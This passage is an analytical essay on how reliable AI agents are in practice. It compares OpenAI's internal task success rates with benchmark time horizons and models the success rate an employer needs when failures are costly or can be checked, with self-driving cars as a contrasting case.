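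### One answer from each model

The study has five different models answer each scenario once each, so it measures success rates but not consistency. A model with a 60 percent success rate might get anywhere from 36 to 60 percent of the tasks right twice in a row.

An employer who needs dependable results would therefore have to find out which tasks a model can complete consistently, and the study is of little help with that. Task length is a poor guide, since models failed even the shortest tasks in the survey about a third of the time in spring 2024. On METR's tasks, a user who needs high reliability can get much higher success rates by giving the model shorter tasks. On the survey's job tasks, dividing the work into pieces a tenth as long would raise a 60 percent success rate only to about 66 percent per piece, and the model would have to get all ten pieces right.

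## Evidence from use: what rates are reached and what rates are required

Researchers chose the tasks in the benchmarks and the job survey. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how well AI agents do the work that the companies' own staff give them. OpenAI's success rates are far below 95 percent. Yet its researchers use agents more every month, which suggests that much of their work doesn't need a rate that high.

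### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI published its data in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

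Those gains are 1.0 and 1.3 in log-odds over seven months, so there is no sign of a plateau at these task lengths. If the success rate on the shorter tasks kept rising at the same pace in log-odds, it would reach 80 percent around August 2027 and 95 percent in mid-2028.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The difference is 2.4 in log-odds, or about 16 months of progress at the pace above. A team that writes serving code could reasonably think AI is far from reliable while colleagues who monitor training runs already depend on it.

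OpenAI explained how it makes such estimates in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent, which the report calls an "agentic classifier", judged whether each session had succeeded. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would have taken a person, but these times were estimates, whereas METR pays people to attempt many of its tasks. OpenAI also left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If a fifth of sessions are uncertain and the measured success rate is 50 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

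OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November figures exclude such successes, although the researcher still got the result. Agents are therefore more useful to people willing to correct them than the unaided rates suggest.

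### How changes in delegation affect the trend

A larger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change. OpenAI cautioned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) noted that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

Agents' average success rate can rise even if the agents never improve. If they always succeed on 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving tasks, the average rises from 30 to 47 percent when monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of these tasks. Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI found that the use of agents for monitoring runs grew notably between January and August.

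Delegation can also push the trend the other way, because researchers hand over higher-level work as they come to trust agents. OpenAI saw signs of that too. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since a three-hour task with a vague goal is harder than a three-hour task with clear instructions. The true gain could therefore be larger or smaller than the published one. OpenAI could check by running each new model on a fixed sample of tasks from March.

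### A possible slowdown at 80 percent

Task length doubles from one band to the other, so comparing them gives a rough slope for the success curve. The table below extends the logistic curve to shorter tasks, assuming that every task in a band has the band's middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
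| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |
| Log-odds lost per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Read literally, this is a slowdown. The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold, or one doubling every five months, while the 80 percent horizon grew by only about a third.

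But the result is fragile. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30 percent instead of 35, the slope would have matched March's and the 80 percent horizon would have grown to 36 minutes. A modest change in what researchers delegated could easily move the success rate in one band by five points. The 80 percent horizon also lies well below two hours, a range where the calculation has no data. So these figures are a reason to look for a slowdown at strict thresholds, but they don't establish one.

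### What Google and Anthropic report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that some components were becoming automated while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

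Google's figure measures how much work agents do without people, which depends on company rules and habits as well as on what the models can do. A programmer who adds one line to an agent's work has contributed to the change, so the 88 percent figure doesn't mean that agents failed 88 percent of the time.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude leads. That share was 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

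METR assessed Anthropic in November and found that its models' benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as evidence that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. The finding is hard to reconcile with a general stall in AI progress. But the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show whether success rates are approaching 95 percent on the company's own work.

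### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Ramez Naam used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that METR's charts, the best-known charts of AI progress, are badly misleading. He made the same argument about forecasts built on them, such as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. To compare the charts and forecasts with internal data, Naam estimated current models' time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks.

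At 80 percent success, the estimates for the companies' own models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114. Naam also estimated an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The rough calculation above gave 16 minutes for OpenAI, so Naam's figure is plausible.

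The larger ratios use a benchmark estimate for the best models anywhere instead of the models the companies were using, so they don't show that the gap grew from 33-fold to 133-fold. Naam's evidence for a growing gap is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That comparison covers only four months, during which delegation was changing.

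Naam responds to three objections of differing strength. One is that ECI may not be the ideal measure, which matters a lot for the 26.7-hour figure. If the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, in line with METR's recent trend, it would have grown from Claude Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes in February to about four and a half hours by September, about a sixth of the figure converted from ECI. Using METR's trend would cut the 133-fold gap to about 22-fold, which is still very large.

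Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, which could explain part of the gap between the world's best models and the ones OpenAI and Google use. That lead wouldn't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because those compare each company's internal results with estimates for its own models.

Another objection is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. Benchmark developers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in someone else's system or to make a mistaken idea work. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 58 percent of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks in October and 44 percent of the feasible longer ones. Repeating the calculation with these rates raises the 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes to 44 minutes, which would shrink a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. If 30 percent were impossible, the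 horizon would be 1 hour 17 minutes.

Impossible tasks could thus account for a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Like faulty test items, they would also cap the success rate. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, neither an agent nor a person could exceed 80 percent. We won't know what success rate is achievable until someone gives a sample of the same requests to skilled colleagues, with the same instructions and no chance to ask questions.

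A gap this large between two kinds of work isn't unusual either. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks at the same success rate. METR also warned that benchmarks can overstate models' abilities, because any task a computer can grade can also be used for training. Newsroom America similarly reported that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

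A different mix of tasks is therefore the best-supported explanation for the gap between benchmarks and internal work. Weak evidence also suggests a slowdown at 80 percent. The data don't support a ceiling, since success rates at both published lengths at least doubled in seven months.

### Where a 95 percent requirement comes from

An employer cannot judge from these figures alone whether 46 or 79 percent is enough, because that depends on the value of a success, the harm from a failure, and whether anyone can catch the failure in time.

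Let V be the value of a successful result, c the cost of running the agent and L the loss from a failure. With a success probability of p, the expected gain from delegating a task is

p × V − (1 − p) × L − c

This is positive when

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

If a task is worth 100 when it succeeds, costs 5 to run and loses 100 when it fails, delegating it is worthwhile above a success rate of 52.5 percent. If a failure loses 2,000 instead, the success rate has to exceed 95.5 percent. A 95 percent requirement therefore makes sense when an uncaught failure does about 20 times as much harm as a success does good.

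Checking changes the result completely. Suppose a check costs 20 and catches every failure before it does harm. The loss disappears from the formula, and the agent only has to earn back 25, so a success rate of 25 percent is enough. That happens to be the rate OpenAI estimated for serving code. If the check catches only 90 percent of failures, a tenth of the loss remains:

| Loss from a failure | Required rate, no check | Check catches 90 percent | Check catches everything |
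| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 52.5 percent | 32 percent | 25 percent |
| 500 | 84 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 2,000 | 95.5 percent | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 4,650 | 98 percent | 87 percent | 25 percent |

The last row matches the 98 percent that METR gives for tasks that are both "reliability-critical and poorly verifiable", and the table shows why both conditions matter. If a failure loses 46 times as much as a success gains, the required rate is 98 percent when nobody can check the result and 25 percent when an easy check catches every failure. The 99.9 percent that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes agents working alone would correspond to a failure that loses about 950 times as much as a success gains.

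The formula compares delegating a task to the agent with leaving it undone, but usually a person could do it instead. If that person charges 60 and succeeds 99 percent of the time, the agent must also beat the expected gain from hiring them. This raises the required rate more when a failure loses less, from 52.5 to 71.5 percent for a loss of 100 but only from 95.5 to 96.4 percent for a loss of 2,000.

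Another threshold determines when to stop checking. If a perfect check costs 20 and an uncaught failure loses 2,000, checking is worthwhile until the failure rate drops below 1 percent. So an employer should start using the agent at 25 percent success and stop checking its work at 99 percent. Between those rates, every improvement is worth money because more of the checked results are usable. Automation may still look stalled from outside, since a person stays involved throughout that range.

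Checks may also get more expensive as agents improve. METR points out that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour. If a check costs 50 instead of 20, the required rate rises from 25 to 55 percent. But longer tasks are also worth more, so the required rate rises only if the cost of checking grows faster than the value of the work.

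OpenAI's own researchers evidently work in the part of the table where failures do little harm or are easy to catch. In October, the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices for outside customers, 62 percent more than in September. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. They also complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. Heavy use doesn't prove that the agents are worth their cost, but people who needed agents to succeed unaided 95 percent of the time would hardly delegate this much work to agents that succeed 46 percent of the time.

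### Self-driving cars

Driving is close to the opposite case. The harm from a crash can vastly outweigh the value of a trip, and nobody can check the car's decisions before they take effect. Driving is the usual example of high reliability taking a long time to achieve, and it is the example Ho chose.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, calls improving reliability a "march of nines", in which each further nine takes about the same work. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in October 2025, he recalled taking a perfect demonstration drive in a Google car around 2014 and thinking the technology was very close. His team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines in about five years.

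That is roughly two years per nine, which matches the constant hazard model when horizons double every seven months. At that pace, going from 90 to 99.999 percent would take between seven and ten years. Karpathy gave an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the history of Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009. In 2015, the project carried a passenger on a public road in a car with no driver. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. It gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025.

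Waymo's safety record by then was far beyond a 95 percent standard. The company calculated that in 96 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2025, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and about 80 percent fewer with any injury. Human drivers have an injury crash only once in several hundred thousand miles, so they already complete well over 99.99 percent of short city trips without one.

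Waymo made these comparisons itself, and its cars operate under favorable conditions. They drive only in areas the company has prepared for, and they can get guidance from remote staff in confusing situations. Rare events still cause problems. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service.

The record still shows slow, continuing gains, with no plateau below the required rate. For years, the public could not ride in driverless taxis, even though the cars were making fewer and fewer mistakes. Then the service met the standard in one area after another and grew 25-fold in two years. Other work may involve a similar wait if its failures are as serious and can't be caught beforehand. A programmer who can test an agent's code before using it doesn't have to wait for the agent to become that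 reliable.
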